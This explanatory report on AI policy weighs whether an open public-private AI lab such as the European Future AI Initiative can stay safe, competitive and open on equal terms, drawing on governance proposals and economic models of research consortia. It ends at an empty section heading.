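# Whether a public-private AI lab can stay safe and competitive while open to firms on equal terms

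## What is an open public-private AI lab, and what would it have to achieve?

A public-private AI lab is an organisation that governments and companies fund and govern together to develop artificial intelligence models. An open lab lets any firm take part on equal terms, meaning that the same published conditions apply to all. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlined a related idea, a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop and distribute advanced AI as an international public-private partnership. On 2 December 2026, seven European states and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit lab that combines public computing power with private investment.

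People who favour such labs tend to want them to be open to anyone, keep up with private companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year, and keep dangerous systems under control. Two people can agree on all of these goals and still mean incompatible things by them, so the goals need to be defined before anyone can say whether a lab could achieve them.

### How a company builds a frontier model

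An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called model weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does well on its training material. The finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model or alter it through further training. A customer who reaches the model through a website or programming interface can use it only as long as the owner allows.

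Training and running models takes compute, meaning specialised chips and time on them. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general ability at its time, so models lose the label as better ones appear. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, used a definition that is easier to measure, counting a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released. It found that the cost of training such models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year.

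Before the training run that produces a released model, a company runs experiments at various scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on final runs. Using stock-market filings, they put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies.

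If most of the money goes to finding out what works, a follower that already knows should be able to catch up for less. Final training runs should then take a larger share of spending at companies further behind. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't really, but three companies are too few to settle the question. The split between exploration and final runs matters for a shared lab either way, because both the finished models and the knowledge of which ideas fail would be valuable.

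### Why anyone wants a shared lab

Cost is the most obvious reason for a public-private lab. Anthropic, a leading American AI company, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In all of 2023 it spent $433 million. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to operate. The French presidency's launch text for the European initiative, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), relies on this point, arguing that the research is too long-term for venture capital alone, too demanding for academic labs, and beyond what any single European country or company could assemble.

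Pooling resources would help other organizations with the cost, but it's not obvious that the leading companies need it, because they can apparently still raise the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute, even though the largest labs are planning infrastructure worth tens to hundreds of billions of dollars.

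Epoch AI counted five labs at the frontier of compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI. All of them belong to American companies. Other firms either buy access to these labs' models or use less capable ones.

Customers who buy access to an AI model can lose it suddenly, as Anthropic's did on 12 June 2026. The US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Sorting users by nationality on a shared cloud service was impractical (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*), so Anthropic switched both models off worldwide that night. By several accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models rather than on chips. It lasted until 30 June, when Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access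 the next day (Hürriyet Daily News, *US gov't lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says*).

People disagree about how much this should worry a European firm. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) called the fears overblown. Reiners argued that officials were reacting in haste to an alleged jailbreak (a way round the guardrails that keep a model from producing dangerous output) with the only tool they had, and that a government trying to coerce its allies has less self-destructive ways to do it. That is probably right about motive, but a bank whose software stopped working for two and a half weeks would have little reason to care about motive. Reiners also notes that Washington has given the EU no guarantee of future access to its models or its advanced chips. A European lab that trains on American chips replaces dependence on American models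 with dependence on American chips, though a ban on new sales would take longer to hurt it because it would keep the chips it already owns.

An open lab might also slow the race to develop AI. Developers who fear losing to a rival have a reason to skimp on safety work, and Ho and colleagues worried that the geopolitical rewards of AI would discourage states from regulating it properly. If rivals share the results, being first is worth less. Ho and colleagues also suggested, while flagging the idea as speculative, that joint development could draw countries into accepting common rules. Whether the lab slows the race depends heavily on who joins, because a lab without the leading companies would be another competitor.

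### Consortium or joint venture

In a consortium, organisations pool money, staff or facilities for shared work while staying separate. Ten firms might each lend engineers to a common project and then use the results in their own work. In a joint venture, two or more parent organisations own or control a separate organisation, typically with its own staff and budget. Proposals don't always distinguish between the two. For example, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a plan for a lab under a new intergovernmental body, uses both terms for the same thing.

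The difference matters in practice for AI because someone has to hold the model's weights. A joint venture can keep them in one place under one set of safeguards, while a consortium with no central body has to either choose one member to hold them or give every member a copy.

### Four meanings of equal terms

A promise of equal terms can cover the right to join, the price, access to results, or votes.

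The right to join turns on who decides. Under open membership, any firm that meets the stated conditions gets in, and the existing members have no veto. Under exclusive membership, the members choose whom to admit. (Conditions can do a lot of quiet excluding. A rule that every member must bring 10,000 advanced chips is open on paper.)

Suppose a lab admits any firm that passes a security inspection, charges each member €2 million a year, and lets every member use every finished model. It also gives one vote for each €1 million of founding capital. A carmaker put in €60 million of the original €100 million. A twelve-person software firm joined a year later and put in no capital.

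| | Carmaker | Software firm | Equal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right to join | Passed the inspection | Passed the same inspection | Yes |
| Price | €2 million a year | €2 million a year | Yes |
| Access to results | All finished models | All finished models | Yes |
| Votes | 60 of 100 | None | No |

The software firm has equal terms on everything except a say in how the lab works. Its position is also less secure than the table suggests, because if a simple majority can change the rules, the carmaker alone can raise the fee to €20 million for everybody. The software firm would then have to leave, even though the price would still be the same for every firm.

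"The same price" could mean the same sum or the same formula. Under a formula of 0.01% of revenue, a carmaker with sales of €50 billion pays €5 million a year and a software firm with sales of €3 million pays €300. Both pricing rules set one published condition for everyone, but the two firms will disagree about which is fair.

There are also different levels of access to results. A member might get permission to query the finished model, a copy of its weights, or the lab's records of its experiments. If the lab's spending resembles OpenAI's in 2024, most of its research compute will go toward findings that members with access only to the finished models never see.

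Actual plans mix these senses, as the invented lab does. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative invites all states and firms to take part "on equal footing", but under its plan the member states would manage the lab, and the first seven labs and states to join would get temporary financial and decision-making advantages.

None of this requires a lab to publish its models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A lab could give 500 member firms identical access through an interface without releasing the weights. Another could release its weights for free while three founders make every decision. People call both labs "open". The Élysée describes the European initiative as an open lab built on open science, but open science is a commitment about publishing research and doesn't determine whether firms can join or vote.

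The distinction matters most when a model is dangerous. A lab can withdraw a member's access through an interface the same day, but it can't recall weights that strangers have copied. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) pointed out that users can also remove the guardrails from open-weight models. Even the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, which wants open source code in nearly all critical parts of an AI system, makes an exception for dangerously powerful weights.

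### What would count as competitive

The most demanding standard is that, at any given date, the lab's best model does about as well as the best private one. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which gives some idea of what meeting this standard would cost.

A lab could aim instead to stay a fixed time behind the best models. Researchers already measure this kind of lag for open-weight models. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general model ability. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

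The measured lag of open models depends on the test. On cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute, in the analysis that Semafor covered, found four to seven. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and found a lag of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The lag is probably shorter on public benchmarks because developers tune their models, intentionally or not, to the tests they can see. A lab's promise to stay "six months behind" therefore means little unless it names the test, and a private test is harder to game.

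Staying a fixed time behind the leader would also require a budget that grows with the leader's. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. A lab that simply repeated that spending six months late would be spending about half as much as Anthropic at any given time, and its spending would also quadruple every year. Learning from the leader's results should lower the cost, but nobody has measured well by how much.

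The third standard is making members more productive. The lab meets it if its members do better than they would have done without the lab, for example through better products or lower costs. A brilliant model might not achieve this, while a middling one might if members can adapt it to their work. Firms that join research projects may well be better run to begin with, in which case simply comparing members with outsiders would overstate how useful the lab is.

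Which standard matters depends on the lab's purpose. If the lab is meant as insurance against another shutoff, a model some months behind the frontier is good enough for most uses. If it is meant as industrial policy, the main concern is productivity. Of these purposes, only slowing a race seems to require a lab at the frontier, because the leading companies have little reason to wait for one that trails them.

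### What would count as safe

Careful development means that the lab looks for dangers in its own systems and acts on what it finds. The measures Ho and colleagues list include training methods that restrict dangerous capabilities, risk assessments before training or release, and monitoring afterwards to catch what the assessments missed.

Secure storage means nobody steals the weights. This needs its own test because a lab can assess its models carefully and still have the weights stolen. The thief can then run the model without the lab's monitoring and, after some further training, probably without its guardrails.

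Power to stop means that someone has both the information to judge a system and the authority to delay or halt work on it. The government clearly had the authority in the June 2026 shutoff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were off that night. The dispute is about the information. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no specifics, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. Anthropic also said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find too. Anthropic is not a neutral source. It did not object to the power itself, however, and said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process grounded in technical facts.

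### Where the aims collide

Openness gives firms less reason to invest early, because they can join later on the same terms. It also makes the lab harder to secure, since each new member brings more people and machines through which model weights or secrets could leak. And a lab that stops to check a model loses time to private rivals that don't.

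## What do current projects and proposals say about membership, control and safety?

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is one of the few public-private AI labs that governments have begun to set up. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it in Paris with the European Commission, the EU's executive body. It has founding partners and funding pledges but no working laboratory yet. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of operations.

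The Commission first announced the project in October 2025 as the "Frontier AI Initiative", part of its Apply AI Strategy to get more European companies and public services to use AI. The name no longer includes the word "frontier", and it isn't entirely clear how much of that ambition remains. Telecompaper describes a lab that will work on frontier models so that Europe relies less on American and Chinese providers. The Élysée puts more emphasis on research "beyond large language models" (the type of system behind today's chatbots), keeping talented researchers in Europe, and creating new startups.

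A lab meant to replace American models has to produce a good model soon, but a lab looking for a successor to current methods could do excellent work for years without producing anything a bank or a carmaker can use.

### Who pays for EFAI

EFAI's founding private partners have committed €800 million over five years, an average of €160 million a year. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, and AMD, an American chip designer. Some of the money may not be cash, since *AMD w projekcie EFAI z udziałem Polski* (DYD, 2026), a short Polish news item that draws on AMD's own account, counts both budget and technology contributions towards the total.

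Contributions in kind make "the same price for everyone" harder to define. If a chip company gives the lab processors that cost €40 million to make and would sell for €100 million, it will want credit for €100 million, but a member that paid in cash will think €40 million is closer to the right figure. The chip company, as a member, also has an interest in which chips the lab buys next.

The participating countries plan to add 100 million GPU hours a year for five years on public computers. A GPU hour is one hour of use of a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computation. About 11,400 GPUs running day and night would supply that amount, a small number compared with what the leading private companies have.

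According to the Élysée, EFAI will start with more than €1 billion. If that figure includes the private €800 million, companies are supplying most of the money and governments are mainly supplying machine time. But at an illustrative €2 an hour, the machine time would be worth €1 billion over the five years. Each side could therefore claim to be the bigger contributor, and they would have reason to argue about it if votes followed contributions.

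### Who may join EFAI, and who votes

The founders want EFAI to become a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal body through which EU member states run a digital project together. Several EDICs already exist, including one for language technology. When EFAI launched, the Commission had not yet approved the consortium but promised to speed up the process. Until the Commission approves it, the lab has no founding statutes in force, and so no binding rules on which firms may join or who owns its results.

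EU law settles some questions of membership and control in advance. Under the 2022 decision that created the EDIC, at least three member states must take part, and any other member state that contributes can join later on fair and reasonable terms. Firms have no such right, but the statutes may admit them and set the conditions. Member states must together hold a majority of the votes, however much the firms have paid.

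An EDIC is therefore open to EU governments by law, but open to firms only if the founders allow it. Although small companies have no right to join, the rule on votes may protect those that do. A carmaker that put in 60% of the money, for example, couldn't raise everyone's fees without the support of some governments. A small firm might reasonably prefer an arrangement in which seven governments can outvote it to one in which its largest competitor can.

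The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, recommends that the Frontier AI Initiative have executives who have built a research institute quickly before, a board that mixes technical and political members, and a move away from decisions by consensus. It cites Matt Clifford's founding leadership of the UK AI Safety Institute as a partial model and earlier European projects as a warning.

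Majority voting would probably make the lab faster, but its effect on safety depends on whether members are voting to start a big training run or to stop one. A consensus rule lets any one member prevent a run from starting, but it also lets any one member keep a run going when the others want to stop it. The statutes would therefore need separate rules for starting and stopping runs.

### Who gets EFAI's results

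EFAI's commitment to open science implies that it will publish much of its research. A non-member firm in Texas could then read the same papers as a founding partner in Germany without paying. Membership would have to offer something else, such as contact with the researchers, influence over what they work on, or use of models the lab doesn't release.

European state-aid law, which limits government subsidies to business, may shape that offer. The EU's General Block Exemption Regulation lets governments subsidise certain projects without asking the Commission first. A research facility subsidised this way has to serve several users on transparent and non-discriminatory terms. But a company that has paid at least 10% of the investment costs can be given preferential access, as long as the preference is in proportion to its contribution and the conditions are public.

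On a facility that cost €1 billion, the threshold would be €100 million. Schwarz Digits might well be able to contribute that much, but a twelve-person software firm could not. EFAI's founders may use another legal route, but the exemption shows that European law already accepts it as fair to open a facility to everyone while giving better access to the few companies that helped pay for it.

### Who checks EFAI's safety

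EFAI's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). A committee like this can warn the lab's managers about a dangerous model, but it would need formal power to stop the work. EDIC law doesn't require anyone to have that power, because legislators wrote the law for digital infrastructure in general.

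The closest provision in that law is a veto for the Commission. It applies only where an EU programme helps to fund a project, and only to decisions about the activities that the programme funds. The Commission could therefore block a risky training run that uses EU money, but not one that Schwarz Digits had paid for.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to protect the models from theft. But the act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A non-profit lab that publishes its findings seems to fit this exemption, though less clearly once startups build products on its models. EFAI wants to publish its findings and have startups build on its models, so its founders would be unwise to treat the act as a complete safety plan.

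### Plans for larger labs

People who want a bigger or more international lab disagree mostly about whom to leave out.

Rufo Guerreschi's Global Public Benefit AI Lab, the plan from the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, would be open to almost everyone, though the first seven to join would get temporary advantages. These would compensate them for committing to a lab that may never exist, a risk that much later members wouldn't face. But the advantages cover decisions as well as money, and if early members can vote on when the advantages end, they will have a strong incentive to extend them. A fixed expiry date in the founding agreement would solve this.

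The Centre for Future Generations has also proposed a "CERN for AI", on a far larger scale than EFAI. In 2024 it estimated the cost at €30–35 billion for the first three years. Membership would be tiered, with full rights for a core group of countries and fewer for other partners. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, works roughly this way. Each full member state has one vote and pays according to its national income, while associate members pay less and don't vote. Tiers would also let a country join an AI project without getting access to everything that would be dangerous to leak.

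However, CERN is an odd model for a lab meant to help companies. Its members are states, and nobody needs to keep its findings about particles from a competitor.

People who call for an "Airbus for AI" have a commercial organisation in mind. The label covers several plans, but Airbus's history shows what copying it would involve. French and German manufacturers founded Airbus in 1970 as a consortium, with loans from their governments. A Spanish company joined in 1971, and British Aerospace joined in 1979 with a 20% share. The partners divided the work of building each aircraft and remained separate companies until 2001, when Airbus became a single firm. Airbus competed successfully with Boeing, and its membership was exclusive. Each newcomer needed a share of the work, which had to be taken from the existing partners, so the founders had a strong interest in who joined.

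In a 2025 paper on four possible institutions for frontier AI, the AI policy researcher Haydn Belfield proposed that a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies carry out the largest training runs. Belfield argues that the partnership could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than a project under a big technology company or a single state. This argument implies limits on membership, because a lab that exists partly to keep powerful AI out of hostile hands can't promise to admit every state and would have trouble promising to admit every firm.

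William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, favours a coalition that the United States would lead but not own outright. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, bases this coalition on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A small group of democracies, including countries that the chip industry depends on, would found the coalition, and the United States would hold a narrow majority of the votes. Other countries could join on lesser terms if they accepted the coalition's rules.

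MacAskill limits openness partly because the US government is unlikely to join a project it can't lead, and without US participation the project would lack most of the leading companies. But giving partners real voting power would make it harder for one government, or a few people inside it, to use AGI to seize control.

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in private AI companies, rather than creating a shared lab. The companies would go on developing AI, but with stronger corporate governance, protection against governments seizing the shares, and a framework of rules from the host government. Bostrom's argument is largely practical. Companies and stock markets already exist, whereas a treaty organisation could take years to negotiate, and AGI may arrive before then. He calls the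 model very imperfect but defends it as better than the alternatives.

The table compares these plans with EFAI. Where a plan does not specify a point, the entry is inferred from the plan's legal form or from the organisation it is modelled on.

| Design | Who may join | Who votes | Who gets results | Who can stop work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EFAI | EU states; firms if the statutes allow it | States hold a majority | Everyone, for published research; the rest is open | Unsettled, apart from a Commission veto over EU-funded activities |
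| Global Public Benefit AI Lab | All states and firms | Member states, with extra influence for early joiners | Members; most code is public, but dangerous weights are not | Member states |
| CERN for AI | Core countries fully, others on a lower tier | Core countries | Depends on the tier | The governing board |
| Airbus for AI | Companies that the partners accept | Partners, by share | Customers buy products and partners keep profits | The partners |
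| Belfield's allied partnership | The US, its allies and selected companies | Governments, with the US in the lead | The US and its allies | Member governments and outside regulators |
| MacAskill's international project | Founding democracies, then others on lesser terms | Member countries, with a narrow US majority | Member countries | The US, with partners where a larger majority is necessary |
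| Bostrom's open global investment | Anyone who can buy shares | Shareholders | Customers buy access and shareholders get profits | Company boards and the host government |

### How equal the terms are

Only Guerreschi and Bostrom propose something close to a general right to join. Guerreschi would invite states and firms to take part in a lab. Bostrom would let anyone with money own part of a company, but a stake would give a firm no say in the research and no special access to the models. Governments can also block investors. In the United States, an official committee reviews foreign investments and can recommend that the president block them on security grounds, although it usually doesn't review small stakes that carry no influence.

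The plans from Belfield and MacAskill mainly address which countries may join, and neither includes a promise to firms. A Dutch software company might have no more access than any other customer, even though its government belongs to the project. A treaty could fix this by requiring the lab to serve firms from all member countries on the same conditions, but that would be a commitment beyond country membership.

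Under Bostrom's plan, share prices automatically discourage firms from waiting until others have taken the risk. When a company is worth €100 billion, a 1% stake costs €1 billion. If its research succeeds and its value rises to €500 billion, the same stake costs €5 billion. Firms that waited therefore pay more, although all buyers on a given day face the same price. Guerreschi's early-joiner advantages are a cruder way to get the same effect, since somebody has to decide in advance how much being early is worth.

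CERN's member countries pay according to their means but have equal votes, so a small country gets a lot of influence for little money. This works for governments that want to do physics together, but it would be harder to persuade a company to pay €300 million a year for the same vote as one that pays €200 million.

The plans are harder to separate by access to results, because a member can want either the technology or the profits. In Bostrom's scheme, a shareholder who owns 1% of a company gets 1% of any dividends but has to buy access to the model like everybody else. That is ideal for a pension fund, but it does little for a manufacturer whose competitor has better AI, unless the company also promises to sell to all customers on the same terms. Owning shares in Anthropic would not have protected a foreign investor's access to its models from the June 2026 shutoff.

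None of the plans gives equal votes to all firms. Shareholding comes closest, because equal shares usually carry equal votes, though not always. Meta has a class of shares with ten votes each, which gives Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes with a minority of the stock. The stronger corporate governance that Bostrom calls for would have to address arrangements like this before spreading ownership would also spread control.

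Projects and proposals also differ on who can stop work. Where the members run the lab, the people who would have to halt a dangerous project are the ones who paid for it and want its results. Belfield proposes giving some of this power to national regulators, which would assess risks and approve large training runs in advance. An international agency would monitor the regulators, and states without an approved system of regulation would lose the right to import advanced chips. Bostrom similarly relies on rules from the host government, which doesn't need a seat on the board to enforce them. An outside regulator doesn't need the members' votes, but a government that has invested billions in the lab may find it hard to regulate it independently.

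## Why would firms in a joint lab want to keep others out?

Firms that share research usually still compete for customers. A company in a joint lab therefore gains from a new partner's knowledge but loses sales when that partner's products improve. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1980s, mostly with mathematical models. The models are too simple to predict what a particular lab will do, but they are useful for working out who gains from a membership rule and who will resist it.

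### What firms gain by sharing research

A spillover is knowledge from one firm's research that benefits others who did not pay for it. This happens when an engineer changes jobs, or when a competitor reads a paper and skips six months of failed experiments. Firms do less research than would be best for the economy because they pay the whole cost and get only part of the benefit. Spillovers also tempt firms to free ride, taking the benefits of shared work while contributing less than their share.

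Firms that work in secret also repeat each other's failures. This matters in AI, where most research compute seems to go to experiments. *Research Joint Ventures* (Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, 2022) models two firms choosing among many research projects, only one of which will work. A joint venture pays for each project once and can spend the savings on ideas that neither firm would have tried, so it can be more likely to succeed while spending less in total.

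A joint venture won't always use its savings to search more widely. Suppose each firm earns €10 million now and would earn €14 million if both had the new technology. If having it alone would bring in €16 million, pulling ahead is worth little more than sharing, and the joint venture will search more widely than the two rivals would. If having it alone would bring in €25 million, the rivals will search more widely, unless borrowing is too expensive.

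The leading AI companies have the least reason to pool resources, because they can still raise money and have a lot to gain from being ahead. They are also the companies a frontier lab would most like to attract.

### When joint research means more research

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) analyses two firms that sell the same product. Each firm's research lowers its own production cost and, to a lesser extent, its rival's. The firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to sell. The paper compares firms that set their research budgets separately with firms that set them to maximise joint profit but still compete for customers.

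When a firm's research cuts its own costs, part of the saving spills over to its rival, but the research also makes the firm a stronger competitor. In this model, the two effects on the rival cancel out when half of the saving spills over. If more spills over, research helps the rival on balance, so firms that decide together do more of it than they would separately. If less spills over, research hurts the rival, so they agree to do less.

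For example, suppose the price in euros is 20 minus total output in millions of units, and each unit costs €10 to make before any research. Research that cuts a firm's unit cost by *x* euros costs the firm *x*² million euros.

| Share of the saving that spills over | Each firm's own cost cut, separate budgets | Each firm's own cost cut, joint budget | Price, separate budgets | Price, joint budget |
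| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | €2.63 | €1.59 | €11.23 | €12.06 |
| 80% | €1.75 | €3.13 | €11.23 | €9.58 |

Cooperation hurts customers in the first row and helps them in the second. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in an erratum of the same title, suggested that basic research spills over more than applied development. If so, cooperation is more likely to benefit customers when a lab is looking for a successor to today's AI methods than when it is building a product.

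Partners in a joint venture can choose to share all their research results. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) found in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* that if each firm still sets its own budget, technology improves less and prices are higher than if the firms had worked separately, because each firm leaves the spending to the others. In most versions of their model, customers and firms combined do best when the firms share results and also set budgets together.

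A lab that lets its members decide each year how much to contribute therefore risks having them hold back. The five-year commitments from EFAI's private partners are a better start, although they don't stop a partner from keeping its best researchers in-house.

### Four firms and one association

If an industry has only two firms, a joint lab between them excludes no one. *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies* (Bloch, 1995) models a larger number of firms, which can form associations that lower their members' costs before all the firms compete. In the model, the associations that form are unequal in size and inefficient.

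An example with four firms shows why. The firms sell identical products at a price of 20 minus their total output, as before. Each firm's unit cost is now 10 minus the number of firms in its association, so a firm on its own has a cost of 9 and a member of a three-firm association has a cost of 7. Each firm chooses the output that maximises its own profit, given what the others produce. Profits are in millions of euros.

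| | Three firms inside | All four inside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit cost of the first three | 7 | 6 |
| Unit cost of the fourth | 9 | 6 |
| Total output | 10 | 11.2 |
| Price | 10 | 8.80 |
| Profit of each of the first three | 9 | 7.84 |
| Profit of the fourth | 1 | 7.84 |
| Total profit | 28 | 31.36 |

Admitting the fourth firm cuts the first three firms' unit costs by €1. But it cuts the newcomer's unit cost by €3, and the newcomer then produces so much more that the price falls by €1.20. The first three would earn less on each unit and sell fewer units, so they keep the fourth firm out. The first two would admit the third, because an association of two earns its members only 7.84 each.

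Admitting the fourth firm would raise total profit by 3.36. Customers would gain another 12.72, measured as the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they do pay. But neither the fourth firm nor the customers can vote on whether to admit it.

Yi (1998), in *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains*, used Bloch's model to compare membership rules. Under exclusive membership, about three quarters of the firms form the main association and the rest form a weaker one. Under open membership, all firms end up in one association, because an outsider always gains by joining the larger group.

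If the first three firms in the example couldn't have a closed association, they would still prefer an open one to none. With no association, each of the four firms would earn 4.84.

### Entry fees

An entry fee can persuade the founders to let the fourth firm in. Without a fee, the founders together lose 3.48 by admitting it, and the fourth firm gains 6.84. Any fee between those figures, shared equally among the founders, therefore leaves all four firms better off. With a fee of 5, each founder ends up with 9.51 and the fourth firm with 2.84.

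A fee like this is hard to reconcile with equal terms. Nobody in the example has paid anything to set up the association, so the fee can't be a share of the costs, and the newcomer is instead paying its competitors to give up an advantage over it.

A fee that covers costs is easier to defend. Suppose the three founders each pay 3.50 to build the lab. If a fourth firm can then join for free, each founder ends up with 4.34, less than the 4.84 it would earn with no lab, so nobody builds one. If the fourth firm instead pays a quarter of the cost, all four end up with about 5.2. The founders would prefer to keep it out and earn 5.50, but they would rather build an open lab than none. The open rule therefore has to be set before they build, and they must not be able to change it afterwards.

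The two kinds of fee may be hard to tell apart in practice. Yi points out that members of a large venture have a reason to charge newcomers more than it takes to recover past investments. Yi also notes that small firms complained about the dues at SEMATECH, an American chip-making consortium whose members had to contribute at least $1 million.

Sometimes no entry fee would be acceptable to both the new firm and the existing members. With six firms, the same cost rule and a price of 32 minus output, the sixth firm gains 15.8 by joining, but the other five lose a total of 18.1, so it can't afford to compensate them. Customers would gain about 33 from its entry, far more than the 2.3 shortfall, but they aren't part of the negotiation.

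### When firms would rather stay outside

So far the outsiders have wanted to join, but they may prefer to let the members pay if they can use the lab's results without joining.

In this example, five firms sell at a price of 20 minus their total output, and each benefits fully from everyone's research. Each firm's unit cost is 10 minus the total of all the research, and a firm that contributes *x* pays 2*x*². If all five join and choose their research together, each spends 2.26 on research and earns a profit of 4.26 after that cost. If one firm leaves, the other four cut their research spending to 1.06 each, while the firm that left spends only 0.07 and earns a profit of 4.69. A firm therefore gains by leaving, even though each would earn only 3.16 if all five left.

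Yi and Shin (2000), in *Endogenous formation of research coalitions with spillovers*, analysed which groups survive when firms face this temptation. Heumesser (2008) summarised their simulations in *Designing Research Coalition in Promoting GEOSS*. Between 60% and 100% of the benefit spilled over in these simulations, and with five or more firms, no group that included every firm survived under either membership rule.

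Exclusive membership led to more research than open membership in these simulations. A firm in a large group would like to move to a smaller one, where it could contribute less and still benefit from the large group's work. Open membership lets it move, but under exclusive membership the smaller group can refuse to admit it, so the large group stays large.

This reverses the ranking from the four-firm example, because Bloch's associations share advantages only with members, while in Yi and Shin's model the research benefits everyone. Heumesser also describes a model by the economist Joanna Poyago-Theotoky, in which members share everything with each other and only some of it reaches outsiders. Members stop blocking newcomers only when outsiders get everything anyway, and then outsiders have little reason to pay for membership.

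EFAI could face both problems at once. Firms can free ride on the research it publishes, while members will have a reason to keep rivals away from any models it doesn't release.

### If members sell different things or differ in size

The founders excluded the fourth firm because its products were full substitutes for theirs. If the products are instead only half-substitutes, an extra unit from a competitor lowers a firm's price by half as much as an extra unit of its own. With the same costs, the first three firms then earn 15.25 each without the fourth and 16 each with it, so they let it in for free.

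In a larger group, products need to differ more before everyone is welcome. By Bloch's formula, which Yi reports, an extra unit from a competitor can have at most 40% of the effect of a firm's own if there are four firms, but only 10% if there are 19. (The formula ignores the fact that firms come in whole numbers, which is why 50% still works in the example.)

A joint lab's founders should therefore be willing to admit customers, suppliers and firms in other industries. Two of EFAI's founding partners, a retailer's technology arm and a chip designer, have little reason to exclude each other. An open rule would be tested if another chip designer applied, because the first might object to admitting a competitor.

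Yi's results also depend on how much each new member adds. If each firm's contribution makes the next one sufficiently more valuable, every firm gets in. If each contribution adds less than the last, an industry of eight to 36 firms splits into three groups. Data from different industries might become more valuable as more firms contribute, but extra money for the same experiments probably adds less each time.

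*Strategic Choice of Partners* (Röller, Siebert and Tombak, 2000) extended the Kamien model to firms with unequal costs. It found that a large, efficient firm has less reason to team up with a small rival, because it can gain market share by leaving the rival behind. In data on American research joint ventures, firms were more likely to become partners if they were similar in size. That fits the theory, although large firms may also choose each other because they have similar problems to solve.

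All these models assume that research partners still compete for sales. *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* gives some reason to doubt this. It found that firms became 30% less likely on average to join research ventures after a US policy change that affected the rewards of collusion but not those of joint research. If a lab's members use it to agree on prices, letting in the whole industry could make customers worse off.

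Even without collusion, one big lab isn't always best. Kamien and Zang (1993) found in *Competing Research Joint Ventures* that splitting an all-inclusive venture into two competing ones can lower prices.

### If governments pay part of the cost

Public money doesn't make founders more willing to admit competitors if the founders get it either way. If each member of the four-firm association gets a grant of 2, the founders earn 11 each without the fourth firm and 9.84 with it, so they still refuse to admit it.

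A grant that depends on open membership can make members willing to admit other firms. In the six-firm example, the sixth firm's gain is about 2.2 less than the others' combined loss. A government could cover the shortfall, and customers would gain about 15 times that amount. In the five-firm example, a grant of 0.44 to each member would be enough to stop firms from leaving to free ride. In a 1998 working paper on research coalitions, Yi similarly argues for subsidising consortia that do basic research, because subsidies encourage more firms to take part.

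A government may use its money better by subsidizing some firms more than others. *Endogenous Technology Spillovers in R&D Collaboration Networks* found that subsidies aimed at particular collaborations can do more good than a uniform subsidy. But a government that promises every firm the same terms would find it hard to pay some of them more to join.

Governments can also use their authority. In the early 1990s, three groups were competing to have their system adopted for American high-definition television. The Federal Communications Commission, which was going to choose the system, strongly urged them to join forces, and they did so in 1993. EFAI's member governments will have both kinds of leverage, through their machine time and their votes. They could make the machine time conditional on an open-membership rule, ideally before the founding firms have an advantage to protect.

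### If the lab's work is dangerous

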